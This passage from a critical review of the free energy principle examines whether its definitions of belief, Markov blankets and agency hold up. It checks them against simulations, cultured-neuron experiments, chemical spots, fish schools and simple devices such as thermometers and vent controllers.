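(Q − Γ)∇F = (Q − Γ)∇(ℑ + c) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ

and the system moves in the same way whether c is 0 or 50. This is correct, but it also means that we cannot use the motion to find out what c is, and c is the quantity that measures how accurate the belief is.

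Take the lizard's neuron from the earlier example. The second view pairs each expected firing rate with the actual distribution of outside temperatures, which has a variance of 0.8. Suppose we instead pair every rate with a distribution 5 degrees warmer. The divergence at every reading is then

5²/(2 × 0.8) = 15.6 nats

The free energy F rises by the same amount everywhere, and the lizard's motion fits the equation as well as before. The lizard's beliefs are right on average under the first pairing, but under the second it always takes its surroundings to be 5 degrees warmer than they are on average. A scientist could prefer the first pairing because it has the lower free energy, but then the scientist, rather than the lizard, would be minimising free energy.

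Friston, Da Costa and Parr also grant that the gap is not guaranteed to be constant. They expect it to vary little in practice, because one chooses a form of belief that keeps it small. But the flow depends on the slope of the gap, and a small gap can have a steep slope. For example, a gap of 0.005 × (1 + sin 1000μ) nats never exceeds 0.01 nats, but its slope reaches 5 nats per unit of μ. Whether real systems have gaps like this is an empirical question, and showing that the average divergence is small would not answer it.

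### Whether the inside holds the belief

Moving the belief to the expected internal state avoids the 2013 problems but creates another, because the expected internal state depends only on the blanket. For the lizard's neuron, the expected rate is 20 + 2(s − 30), so anyone who knows the skin reading can calculate it without looking at the neuron. Biehl and colleagues therefore doubt that the internal states, rather than the blanket states themselves, encode the belief.

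In the same example, the expected rate carries 0.80 nats of information about the outside temperature, exactly as much as the skin reading. The neuron's actual rate carries only 0.55 nats, so the belief contains information that the neuron lacks.

A large population of neurons would reduce this loss. If a hundred neurons responded in the same way with independent noise, their average rate would also carry 0.80 nats, to two decimal places. The objection is therefore strongest for small or noisy systems, and for populations whose shared noise does not average out. Even in the best case, the internal states carry no information about the outside beyond what the blanket carries. For example, Friston, Da Costa and Parr count the height of a thermometer's mercury column as internal and the volume of the mercury as active, so anyone who knows the volume can work out the height.

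### The average of a change and the change of an average

Aguilera and colleagues raise a further objection that applies even to systems in the narrow class. The slope of free energy gives a system's average flow at a fixed blanket state, but some presentations of the principle treat this flow as the rate at which the most likely state changes. The two rates can be very different because the blanket state does not stay fixed.

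Imagine two equal metal blocks that touch each other and also lose heat to the room. One is the external state, the other is the sensor, and η and s are their temperatures in degrees above that of the room:

dη/dt = −η + ½s + noise

ds/dt = ½η − s + noise

With equal noise on both, the most likely external temperature is half the sensor's. If the sensor is at 2 degrees, the most likely value of η is 1. The average flow of η at that reading is −1 + 1 = 0, so the slope of free energy predicts no change. But the sensor is cooling at an average rate of 1.5 degrees per minute, so the most likely external temperature falls by 0.75 degrees per minute. The slope is zero because η = 1 is already the best estimate for a reading of 2. It does not show how the best estimate will move when the reading changes, and following that movement is most of what a system has to do to track its surroundings.

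Aguilera and colleagues found the same mismatch in weakly coupled systems in general. To a first approximation, the two rates agree only if there is no noise and the system observes its environment without affecting it. In their simulations, a variable that followed the average flow drifted away from the most likely state like a random walk, even when the noise was very small. In another example, the system spiralled in towards its resting point while the average flow pointed away from it.

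Friston and colleagues have more recently argued that the inference appears only on average, across many trajectories. Aguilera and colleagues compare this with saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one organism will do next. The organism's next move depends on its own history, and averaging at a fixed blanket state removes that history.

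In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepts that these derivations are largely correct and that the state-based version is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He denies that this is fatal to the principle, and conjectures that a version based on paths would restore its explanatory power for a broad range of physical systems. Paths keep the history that the average flow discards, and the path-based version does not require a steady state. But in that version, too, Friston and colleagues define the belief so that it is accurate, and the system's motion does not have to make it accurate.

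## What simulations and experiments have shown

If a definition cannot make a system's beliefs accurate, we have to measure how well the system tracks its surroundings. This is easiest when we can observe the surroundings as fully as the system itself, as in a computer simulation or a dish of neurons that receives only the signals an experimenter sends. Researchers have tried this in three simulations and one experiment on living cells. To judge what each shows about inference, we need to know who chose the generative model p_m, whether anyone measured the actual distribution p\*, whether anyone calculated a divergence, and what result would have counted against the claim.

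### The primordial soup

Friston's 2013 argument came with a simulation he called a primordial soup. It contains 128 subsystems, loosely modelled on large molecules. Each has a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" states that follow the chaotic Lorenz equations. Subsystems affect each other only at short range. They repel strongly when very close, and attract more weakly if their electrochemical states are in step. Another force pulls everything towards the centre. Friston also stopped a random third of the subsystems from influencing the electrochemical states of others.

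He ran the soup for 2,048 simulated seconds. Under some settings the subsystems flew about like a gas or kept blowing each other apart, but under most they settled after about 1,000 seconds into a clump that kept moving. He took the eight most strongly coupled subsystems as internal and identified their blanket from which subsystems had interacted in the last 256 seconds. This put 38 subsystems in the blanket and left 82 external.

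Friston tested whether the inside carried information about the outside. He summarised the internal electrochemical activity as 32 patterns and looked for the combination that best matched each external subsystem's movement. He then repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real link but leaves the movements just as smooth. Five of the 82 external subsystems matched the internal activity better than any did in the reversed data. He gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.00052.

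That probability is too low. The calculation assumes that each real value has a 1 in 82 chance of exceeding the largest reversed value. Under that assumption, the probability of five or more successes is 0.0034, and 0.00052 is the probability of six or more. The largest reversed value is also random, so the chance of exceeding it is not fixed at 1 in 82. If the real and reversed values were independent draws from one distribution, the five largest of all 164 would all be real about 3% of the time. The soup probably contains a correlation between inside and outside, as expected in a coupled system, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

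If the inside encodes changing beliefs about the outside, the two must be correlated, so finding no correlation would have counted against Friston's reading of the simulated soup. But correlations also arise without inference. Friston mentions the pendulum clocks that Christiaan Huygens saw fall into step because they hung from the same beam. Each clock's position predicts the other's, and the beam's movement fully explains this. Friston also acknowledges that the inside might cause the external movements rather than register them. The internal activity that matched the largest external movement seemed to begin before it. He would expect this if the inside modelled the outside, but it would also happen if the inside caused the movement.

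Testing inference requires a belief and a correct answer to compare it with. The matching procedure gives a best guess of an external subsystem's position but no distribution around the guess, so it does not specify q. In the 2013 paper p_m is p\*, so Friston did not have to choose a model, but he did not estimate p\*. Without q and p\*, he could not calculate F or the divergence of the belief from the posterior. He also did not check that the inside and outside were independent given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues later showed that the right wiring does not guarantee this independence.

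In another test, Friston "lesioned" the internal, sensory or active subsystems by stopping them from influencing their neighbours' electrochemical states, and ran the soup for 512 more seconds. Without a lesion, the clump kept its shape. Lesioned active subsystems soon left the interior, and sensory subsystems moved in. Lesioned sensory subsystems drifted outwards, and lesioned internal ones passed through the blanket and beyond it. Friston treats this as evidence that the clump maintains itself by active inference. A simpler explanation is that subsystems attract each other only when they are in step, and a lesion removes some of the influences that keep them in step. Even in the original run, all the subsystems he had silenced at the start ended up at the edge. The lesions show that the clump needs electrochemical coupling to hold together, but they do not distinguish the effect of this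 coupling from that of inference.

### Cultured neurons and two hidden sources

In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) used living cells to test a prediction that could have failed. They grew cortical cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes, 32 of which delivered electrical pulses. Two hidden sources, each on at random half the time, determined the pulses. Sixteen of the 32 electrodes copied source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 with 25% probability, and the other sixteen did the reverse. Separating the sources is like telling two voices apart at a noisy party without being told which guesses are right. Each session had 256 pulse patterns, one a second, followed by about four minutes of rest. Training took 100 sessions, or about 14 hours.

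During training, some neurons came to respond mainly when source 1 was on, and others when source 2 was on. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many forms of learning require, weakened this change. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015) had already reported the change, and it provided most of the 2023 study's recordings without drugs that affect excitability. *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) compared such responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer, but assumed the form of the generative model. The 2023 study tried to recover it from the neurons' responses.

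It starts from a standard equation for a network's activity. A model neuron multiplies each input by a connection strength, adds up the results along with a threshold term, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve:

x = sig(W s + h)

Here s is the pattern of pulses, W the connection strengths, h the threshold term and x the response. Bayes' rule can take the same form, because the log-odds that a source is on equal the prior log-odds plus a contribution from each electrode, and the S-shaped curve turns log-odds into a probability. We can therefore read x as the belief that a source is on, W as beliefs about how the sources drive the electrodes, and part of h as the prior. Isomura and colleagues integrate the activity equation to get a cost function, and show that it equals F for a model with two on-off sources, apart from terms that become negligible over a long run. Changing W to lower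 the same cost gives a learning rule in which connections strengthen when an input and a response occur together, and a correction keeps them from growing without limit.

The researchers chose the form of p_m to match the process they had built, and estimated p_m's prior and starting connection strengths from each culture. They knew the part of p\* that describes the sources and pulses because they had programmed it.

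If the threshold encodes the prior, changing the neurons' excitability should change the prior even if the stimuli stay the same. In simulations, the network learned to separate the sources when the prior was correct, at 0.5, but learned poorly when it was 0.2 or 0.8. Isomura and colleagues then treated some cultures with bicuculline, which blocks inhibition, and others with diazepam, which strengthens it. In the new recordings, the average response to a pulse pattern was 3.7 spikes with bicuculline, 3.0 with neither drug and 2.3 with diazepam. Both drugs impaired learning, as expected from the simulations. But neurons that are too excitable or too quiet might also learn poorly for reasons unrelated to a Bayesian prior. The researchers also have no separate measurement of the prior, because they estimate it from the average response after rescaling responses to between 0 and 1.

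In a harder test, Isomura and colleagues forecast sessions 11 to 100 from the first 10. They estimated the thresholds and starting connection strengths from the early sessions, then let the model respond and learn by itself. In 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%. They also report predicting more than 80% of the neuronal responses in session 100.

The 4% is a squared error divided by the squared size of the strengths, so it allows a typical discrepancy of up to 20%. The researchers also calculated the "observed" strengths by putting the later responses into the model's own formula, rather than by measuring synapses. On their scale, a neuron whose responses don't depend on the sources has strengths of 0.5 throughout, while one that follows source 1 perfectly has strengths between 0.125 and 0.875. If a culture went from the first state to the second,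 a forecast of no learning would have an error of 24%. If it got a third of the way, the same forecast would have an error of about 3%. An error below 4% is therefore impressive only if the cultures learned a lot.

The forecast also relied partly on later data. The researchers used average responses over all 100 sessions, including the 90 they were predicting, to decide which electrodes followed which source. Every session repeated the same 256 pulse patterns, so the forecast was not tested on new ones.

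Isomura and colleagues also calculated F from the observed responses. F fell during training, and it fell faster when each electrode carried a single source. The fitted beliefs about how the sources drive the electrodes moved closer to an ideal observer's, as measured by squared error rather than KL divergence. But the researchers had derived F from the network equations, so any culture that obeys those equations and the learning rule will lower it. The experiment can show that the equations fit, and a failed forecast would have counted against the idea that one cost function governs both activity and learning in these cultures.

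The paper accepts that mapping a network onto a Bayesian model is not evidence alone, because the principle can arguably describe any biological data. The forecast is evidence only for a particular network with a particular learning rule. A neuroscientist could write down the same rule and make the same forecast without mentioning free energy. The main results do not compare the forecast with those from other learning rules. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, nevertheless calls the study the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational Bayesian inference. The study is more direct evidence than the simulated soup because real cells changed roughly as the model predicted.

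### Do chemical spots have Markov blankets?

*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?*, published by John Pearson in October 2026, tests the blanket condition, which the experiment on neurons did not. It uses a simulation of two chemicals that diffuse and react. A substrate enters everywhere at a steady rate, and an activator consumes it to make more of itself. Under the right conditions, the activator forms spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die. Diffusion acts over short distances, and Friston had argued in 2013 that short-range interactions make a Markov blanket almost inevitable. The spots also meet his condition that a boundary should change slowly, at least by one measure, because a typical spot moves only 3% of its radius in the time the background chemistry takes to settle.

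For each spot, Pearson averaged the activator's concentration in the core (μ) and in a ring just outside the edge (η). As the blanket state b he used the *flux*, the net flow of each chemical across the edge. He then measured how far the spots depart from the blanket condition by the *conditional mutual information*:

MI(μ; η | b) = E_p\*[D_KL[p\*(μ, η | b) ‖ p\*(μ | b) × p\*(η | b)]]

This is the average divergence of the actual distribution from what it would be if the inside and outside were independent given the boundary. It is zero for a perfect blanket. Unlike F, it contains neither q nor p_m, so it does not depend on the choice of generative model. He estimated it from 96,315 observations of spots in one long run.

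The core and the ring shared 0.075 nats of information before conditioning on the flux at the boundary. If the flux were a Markov blanket, conditioning on it would reduce that number to zero, but the number rose to 0.130 nats. A linear test had suggested that the flux partly separated the core from the ring, since it removed about 38% of their shared variance, but that test misses nonlinear dependence.

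Conditioning on the flux can increase the dependence between the two sides because the flux is a *collider*, meaning that both sides affect it. The heat flowing through a wall, for example, depends on the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. Once we know the flow, we can work out the outdoor temperature from the indoor one, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. When Pearson used the concentrations at the spot's edge as the blanket state, the dependence fell by only about a fifth, to 0.061 nats.

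He next added information about a band of the surrounding chemicals, and measured the dependence between the core and a ring beyond the band. He did the same for disks of equal size in the gaps between spots. The dependence that remained, in nats, was as follows (values below zero are noise in the estimate):

| | Flux only, no band | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
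| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Disks with no spot | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

A band 24 pixels wide, slightly more than a spot's radius, separates the inside of the spot from what lies beyond the band. For a patch of empty field, a band only 16 pixels wide is enough. Diffusion alone therefore produces this kind of blanket, so having one does not distinguish a spot from its surroundings.

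The test could have supported Friston's expectation if flux or edge concentration had brought the dependence between the two sides close to zero. Neither did, which counts against thin blankets in this system as long as these variables describe the boundary well enough. Averaging over the core and the ring cannot create a dependence that the full states lack, provided the averaged regions do not depend on the concentrations. But a simplified description of the boundary can leave out information that would have made the two sides independent. Pearson also looked at single moments, whereas the path version of the principle requires independence only given the boundary's whole history. The principle also assumes random noise, and his chemistry has none.

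He calculated F despite the missing blanket. He treated the flux as the observation and the outside concentration as the hidden cause. He fitted a Gaussian prior and likelihood to the simulated data, so his p_m approximates p\*. His q was the best linear estimate of the outside concentration from the inside one. Averaged over 689 divisions, F rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards. F exceeded the surprisal of the flux by a median of 0.010 nats. This gap is the divergence of q from the model's posterior, so q and the posterior were nearly equal.

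The belief was on average only 0.028 nats from the prior, so the spot's interior hardly affected it. The posterior was also close to the prior, so the belief and the posterior were bound to be close to each other. That closeness alone could be mistaken for almost perfect inference. F also had a correlation of 0.93 with a simple measure of how far a spot's profile was from the average spot's profile.

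Pearson uses q as a mathematical device to make F well defined and computable. He warns that calling it an "approximate posterior" should not suggest that the spot infers anything. The equations for the chemicals contain neither q nor the averages from which he built it, and he could have calculated the same F whether or not the spots performed inference.

### When a school of fish can count as one observer

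*Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) applies Bayesian mechanics to a simulated school of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. Each fish swims more slowly where it is darker, stays near its neighbours and tends to align with them. The school finds and follows a moving patch of shade, even though no fish estimates which way the water gets darker.

Heins chose a generative model for the school as a whole. The hidden state η is the darkness gradient, the direction and rate at which the water gets darker, and the observations are the speeds of the fish. For fish i and j at positions x_i and x_j,

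v_i − v_j ≈ κ η · (x_i − x_j)

where κ is negative because fish slow down in the dark. If two fish swim side by side and the eastern one is slower, it is probably darker to the east. The pair provides no evidence about north and south, but a third fish to the north or south would. Heins combined such evidence from four overlapping patches of the school, giving more weight to the more precise estimates, to obtain one belief about the gradient.

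Because he had simulated the light, he could compare the belief with the truth. He measured how closely their directions agreed by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine averaged 0.97 for schools of 64 fish but 0.54 for schools of 256, which are so spread out that the gradient differs from one part of the school to another. When he shuffled the speeds of nearby fish before calculating the belief, the cosine dropped to almost zero.

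The belief's variance was a less reliable measure of its accuracy. If the variance is right, the squared error divided by the variance should average 1. For the patches, this ratio reached 2.98 in schools of 128. In a separate check on schools of 64, a region that should have contained the true gradient 95% of the time contained it only 47% of the time. Heins did not calculate the KL divergence between the belief and an independently known posterior, so this comparison with known gradients takes its place.

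Heins lists three results that would count against his account if the model and its parameters stayed fixed: systematic errors in direction, uncertainty that does not track the error, and a failure to predict how the school's movement responds to changes. The second already occurs to some extent in larger schools. Heins also chose the model from 20 candidates, partly by how well they predicted the school's behaviour, and the fits he reports come from the same simulations he used to choose it. He says the model should be tested on new simulations.

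An accurate estimate shows that a biologist can extract information about the gradient from the fish's speeds and positions, but not that the school uses this information as a belief. The shuffling does not show this either, because Heins changed only the numbers in his calculation, while the fish swam as before. The school's movements are better evidence. A forecast that combined the inferred gradient with the school's previous direction predicted its next movement better than shuffled forecasts did. But the forecast matched the movements of larger schools less closely, even though those schools were better at finding the dark.

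Heins proposes a stricter test for reading a group, such as a school of fish, as Bayesian. The test uses a fixed rule for reading a belief from the school's physical state and compares two ways of getting the next belief. One updates the present belief by the proposed inference rule. The other lets the school move and then reads the belief from its new state. If both give about the same answer across many states and disturbances, the school's motion implements the inference. Heins has not yet carried out the test. One obstacle is that his calculation retains earlier evidence, and he has not identified what in the school could store it. The test would also suit neurons and lizards, and a system could fail it because neither rule may change to fit the result.

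### What reviews say about active inference

Most of the remaining evidence concerns human perception, choice and movement. *Prediction in action*, a review of work on planning, decisions and motor control, identifies predictions that active inference makes but its leading rivals do not. For example, people should choose the more informative of two otherwise equally good options. The brain should also dampen sensation early and broadly when a movement begins, because evidence that the body is still would otherwise conflict with the prediction that it is moving. The review finds existing results broadly consistent with some of these predictions, but calls the support "fragmentary" because few experiments were designed to distinguish active inference from other theories.

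*Active Inference in Psychology and Psychiatry* (2024) is more favourable, describing the theory's rapid uptake among psychologists and its application to topics ranging from emotions and illusions to consciousness. This breadth shows that active inference is a flexible way to build models, but not that the models predict better than others. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* (2025) reports that researchers have fitted such models to behaviour and obtained parameters that distinguish patients from healthy people, and expert athletes from novices, though few studies have done this for social behaviour. These results are better evidence that the models are useful than that they describe how the brain works, because a parameter can be a good marker of illness even if the model's mechanism is wrong.

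Bowman, Collins and colleagues point out in *Is Predictive Coding Falsifiable?* that, in basic versions of predictive coding, an expected stimulus should cause little prediction error and so little response in the brain. A larger response to the more expected of two stimuli would therefore count against those versions. Versions that weight errors by precision, the inverse of variance, are harder to test. If the expected stimulus causes an error of 1 with a variance of 0.1, its weighted error is 10, while an unexpected stimulus that causes an error of 5 with a variance of 1 has a weighted error of only 5. Without an independent estimate of precision, an experimenter could not count a larger response to the expected stimulus against these versions.

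*The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (2025) fitted an active inference model and two reinforcement learning models, which learn from reward, to each participant's choices. It compared them using a score that improves with better fit but includes a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The active inference model had five such parameters, while the reinforcement learning models had two and three. With 100 choices, each extra parameter would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 2.3 nats to offset its penalty.

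Such a comparison can favour expected free energy over particular rivals as an explanation of particular choices, but it does not test the free energy principle itself. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, which defends the principle, similarly describes experimental verification as mainly weighing the evidence that data provide for particular models.

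## What it takes to call such a system an agent

Pearson could calculate a free energy for a chemical spot without supposing that the spot infers anything. In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr go further with a simpler object, a mercury thermometer. They write that it can be seen as a physical system responding to forces and flows of heat, or as measuring, and therefore inferring, the temperature around it. The air temperature is the external state, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb is the sensory state, the volume of the mercury is the active state, and the height of the column is the internal state. Each expected height corresponds to a distribution of air temperatures, which is the belief, q.

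Suppose the air temperature in a room has a variance of 4, and the bulb's temperature differs from it by an error with a variance of 1. When the thermometer reads 20 °C, the belief has a mean of 20.4 °C if it hangs in a kitchen that averages 22 °C, and 19.6 °C if it hangs in a hallway that averages 18 °C. The thermometer is in the same state in both rooms, but the beliefs differ because the definition takes them from p\*, the actual frequencies in each place. If we also read p\* as preferences, we must say that the thermometer prefers 22 °C in the kitchen and 18 °C in the hallway, though it does nothing noticeable to bring about either.

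Saying that the thermometer "infers" therefore adds only that the height of its column carries information about the air. "Believes" adds a rule that somebody else applies to turn a height into a distribution, and "wants" adds only a record of what usually happens. These words normally imply more. A person can be wrong about how warm a place usually is, and a person who wants to be warm will act differently when it gets cold. Friston, Da Costa and Parr think the example's value lies in design, but instrument makers have built thermometers since the seventeenth century without starting from a generative model.

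### A principle that covers everything

Steven Byrnes objects to drawing specific conclusions from something as general as the free energy principle. Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of the physics of motion, applies to atoms as well as stars, so it would be nonsense to say that stars burn hydrogen because of it. Byrnes thinks it is equally wrong to say that an agent learns an internal model of its environment in order to minimise free energy. He imagines a very simple organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings. It would have no use for learning, yet the principle would apply to it as much as to any other living thing.

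One defender replied that even a rock "learns" about its environment, because its temperature is an inference about the temperature outside. This makes the general claim true by counting what a thermometer does as learning. The same defender added that active inference is a substantive theory of agents and does not follow from the free energy principle. That concedes Byrnes's main point, since any specific facts about agents would then have to come from active inference.

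Another reader pointed out that Hamiltonian mechanics is itself close to a tautology, and physicists still use it. Byrnes answered that anyone who works on practical problems in physics keeps running into Hamiltonian mechanics. He had yet to see a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to discuss in terms of free energy.

A third defence is that the research aims at definitions. Mathematicians once assumed that any property defines a set, and only discovered that this leads to contradictions when they tried to formalise set theory. Similarly, we may not learn whether our idea of a belief is compatible with physics until somebody writes down exactly how matter can have one. Byrnes said he would be interested in a definition that counted him as an agent but not a rock or a flame, though he would first try to restate it without free energy. The defence is reasonable, but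 it makes the principle's value depend on whether the definitions succeed.

### Drawing the line by wiring and noise

In their paper on the path version of the principle, Friston and colleagues call anything with a suitable boundary a *particle*, whatever its size. An *inert* particle has no active states, so its inside cannot affect its surroundings. An *active* particle has at least one active state. They say that this distinction excludes panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind, because claims about inference can only concern active particles. Nobody could observe whether an inert particle, such as the interior of a black hole, minimises free energy.

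Requiring an agent to have active states excludes very little in practice. A thermometer has them because the volume of its mercury is an active state. A stone can have them too, if we call its outer layer sensory and the layer beneath it active, as Friston does with a cell's membrane and the filaments under it.

Even for active particles, Friston and colleagues hold that one can only say it "looks as if" internal states make inferences, because internal states are by definition unmeasurable. When neuroscientists record from a neuron, the electrode gives the neuron a new way to affect the outside world, so strictly speaking it is no longer an internal state during the recording.

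A *conservative* particle is an active particle whose own states have almost no random noise. Friston and colleagues derived expected free energy from physics for this kind of system, and they suggest that all large objects may be conservative particles.

A *strange* particle is a conservative particle whose active states do not directly influence its internal states. Its inside can register its actions only through their effects on its senses, so the belief covers actions as well as the outside world:

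q(external path, active path) = p\*(external path, active path | sensory path)

Friston and colleagues illustrate this with a fish. An observer sees it searching for food, but the fish believes it is moving through the water in a fortunate way that brings food to its mouth. Its actions make this belief come true, although it does not know it is the one acting. They add that a fish could still learn which of its internal signals go with which sensations, and so become aware that it can control the consequences of its actions.

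The thermometer is not strange, because the volume of the mercury directly sets the height of the column. An electronic thermostat does seem to be strange. Its chip stores a number that depends on a temperature probe, and the heater can change that number only by warming the room and then the probe. If noise is negligible and different probe histories produce different histories of the stored number, the thermostat meets the definition. After a rapid rise in temperature, the chip would count as believing that the heater is probably on.

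Friston and colleagues give the thermostat as an example of the simpler, conservative kind of behaviour, and they associate strange particles with planning. But the wiring does not guarantee planning, because they deliberately leave open how far into the future a particle's model extends. Some particles merely react, while others are curious. The model's time horizon probably distinguishes a fish from a thermostat better than the wiring does, but it is not part of the definition.

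### Agents without noise

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) distinguish people from small particles by noise alone. They call people *precise agents*, which respond deterministically to their environment, as does a boulder warming in the sun. The authors also say that agency means controlling one's actions and using them to influence the environment, but their derivation does not use this requirement.

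Let h be the agent's history so far and a its future actions. For a precise agent they derive

−ln p\*(a | h) = E_p\*(η, s | a, h)[ln p\*(η | a, h) − ln p\*(η, s | h)]

The right-hand side is an expected free energy, which is lower for more probable courses of action. The distribution p\*(η, s | a, h) is interpreted as the agent's predictions and p\*(η, s | h) as its preferences. Both come from the actual distribution and differ only in whether they are conditioned on the agent's future actions.

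For example, a lizard might live where 30% of mornings are sunny, basking whenever the sun is out and staying in its burrow whenever it is cloudy. Given that it basks, the predicted probability of sun is 1. Its "preferences" are set to the frequencies of the weather, 0.3 for sun and 0.7 for cloud. The expected free energy is therefore −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats, for basking and −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats, for staying in the burrow. These scores correctly imply that the lizard basks on 30% of mornings. But they also imply that it prefers cloud, even though it never misses the sun, and that its preference would reverse if it moved somewhere with mostly sunny mornings.

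In simulations, Da Costa and colleagues specify the agent's preferences themselves. One upper arm of a maze gives $1,000, the other takes away $1,000, and a cue in the lower arm shows which is which. The active inference agent visits the cue first and then collects the money. Guessing an upper arm first would earn the same on average over two moves, but would risk a loss. They present this caution as an advantage of active inference, but note that a plain reward maximiser would behave identically if the loss were $1,001 and staying in the middle cost $1. So we can't tell from the visit to the cue whether the agent dislikes risk or has slightly different rewards. They build caution into the objective because tuning rewards by hand is difficult in complex environments.

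### Beliefs that must update consistently

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, take a different approach, which does not derive the model from the environment. They start with a *machine*, which has a set of internal states and a rule for how each input changes them. To interpret the machine, one assigns a belief to every state and supplies a model of how hidden causes produce inputs. The interpretation is *consistent* only if the beliefs update by Bayes' rule under that model. If input s moves the machine from state μ to state μ′, and the hidden cause does not change, then

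q(η | μ′) = p_m(s | η) × q(η | μ) / p_m(s | μ)

where p_m(s | μ) is the probability of the input under the model and the machine's current belief. A more general version covers hidden causes that change over time. Inputs that the model considers impossible place no constraint on the next belief.

Take a controller that opens a greenhouse vent, adapted from one of their examples. It stores a single number, which goes up by one after a high sensor reading and down by one after a low reading, and it opens the vent when the number is at least 1. The weather outside is either warm or cold and does not change. Here are two interpretations:

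- In the first, high readings have a probability of 0.75 in warm weather and 0.25 in cold weather.
- In the second, the sensor works backwards, so high readings have a probability of 0.25 in warm weather and 0.75 in cold weather.

Both give warm weather a probability of 0.5 when the count is zero. Under the first, each high reading multiplies the odds of warm weather by three, and under the second it divides them by three:

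| Count | Belief in warm, first interpretation | Belief in warm, second interpretation | Vent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Closed |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Closed |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Open |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Open |

Both interpretations are consistent, so we cannot determine from the controller's workings whether a count of 2 means that it is probably warm or probably cold. Virgo and colleagues accept that the interpretation is partly a matter of choice, and they leave open whether wider facts could settle it, such as what the designer intended or what evolution selected for.

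The test still rules out a lot. Suppose the count cannot go above 2, and under the model the weather never changes and both readings are possible in either kind of weather. A high reading at 2 leaves the count unchanged, so it must also leave the belief unchanged. This is possible only if the belief is already certain or the reading is uninformative. If the belief is certain, a low reading cannot change it either, so every lower count must have the same certainty. In either case, the counter never learns anything. It can learn only if the model rules some readings out, for example by allowing high readings only in warm weather and low readings only in cold. This exception arises because any belief may follow a reading that is impossible under the model.

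Noise is an even bigger problem. Virgo and colleagues show that if a machine with finitely many states can move from any state to any other under every input, however rarely, every state must have the same belief. Real counters have a limited number of digits and neurons are noisy, so the exact test may exclude the systems that people most want to call agents. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate inference but do not give any.

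Their approach gives a clear meaning to being wrong about the world. Suppose high readings actually have a probability of 0.9 in warm weather and 0.3 in cold. A high reading is then three times as likely in warm weather as in cold, while a low reading is seven times as likely in cold weather as in warm, so one of each should make cold weather more probable than before. But one of each returns the controller to its starting count. Any consistent interpretation in which it learns about unchanging weather must therefore treat high and low readings as equally strong evidence, although in this case they are not. On the second view, the model is p\* and cannot be wrong in this way.

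Virgo and colleagues suggest that an important idea behind the free energy principle may be that the best model is the one closest to the true environment. One could then use p\* to choose among the consistent interpretations. If warm weather does produce more high readings, the first interpretation of the controller is better than the second. The choice of interpretation would then depend on the environment, and the controller could still be mistaken, though always choosing the most accurate interpretation could hide some of its errors.

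### Adding goals

A machine that only updates beliefs is a reasoner. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) define an agent as a machine together with a POMDP, such that the machine's beliefs update consistently and its actions maximise expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard description of a decision problem in which someone acts without seeing the true state of the world. It specifies hidden states, how actions change them, what readings they produce, and a reward for each action in each state. Biehl and Virgo construct one such machine from a problem whose best strategy was already known.

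The vent controller qualifies as an agent. Suppose that opening the vent has a reward of 1 in warm weather and −2 in cold, and that keeping it closed has a reward of zero. Opening is then better when the probability of warm weather exceeds two-thirds. Under the first interpretation, the probability exceeds two-thirds at a count of 1, which is exactly when the controller opens the vent. The second interpretation works equally well if we swap the rewards for opening in warm and cold weather. We can therefore describe the controller as wanting the vent open in warm weather and believing that it is warm, or as wanting it open in cold weather and believing that it is cold.

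Biehl and Virgo do not require the reward to exist physically, and the machine never observes it. This makes it too easy to interpret some systems as pursuing a goal. If every action has the same reward, every action is optimal, so even a machine with a trivial model qualifies. To exclude rocks, the definition would have to require informative beliefs and a goal that favours some actions over others, and even then a thermostat might qualify.

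The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating something as an agent when doing so improves our predictions of its behaviour. Biehl and Virgo ask instead whether its physical workings are consistent with the beliefs and goals we ascribe to it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), from the same research programme, interprets only outward behaviour. This avoids having to examine the system's internal states, but it leaves out the evidence they provide about how its beliefs update.

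### What each claim requires

The claim that the controller "minimises free energy" requires specifying both q and p_m. Suppose the count is zero and a high reading arrives. Under the first interpretation, keeping the belief in warm weather at 0.5 gives an F of 0.837 nats, while moving to a count of 1 raises that belief to 0.75 and lowers F to 0.693. But if we take the beliefs from the first interpretation and the model from the second, the same move raises F to 1.242 nats. Whoever makes the claim must therefore fix q and p_m in advance, then measure the inputs and internal states to see whether F falls. On the second view p_m is p\*, so they must also measure how often internal, boundary and external states occur together.

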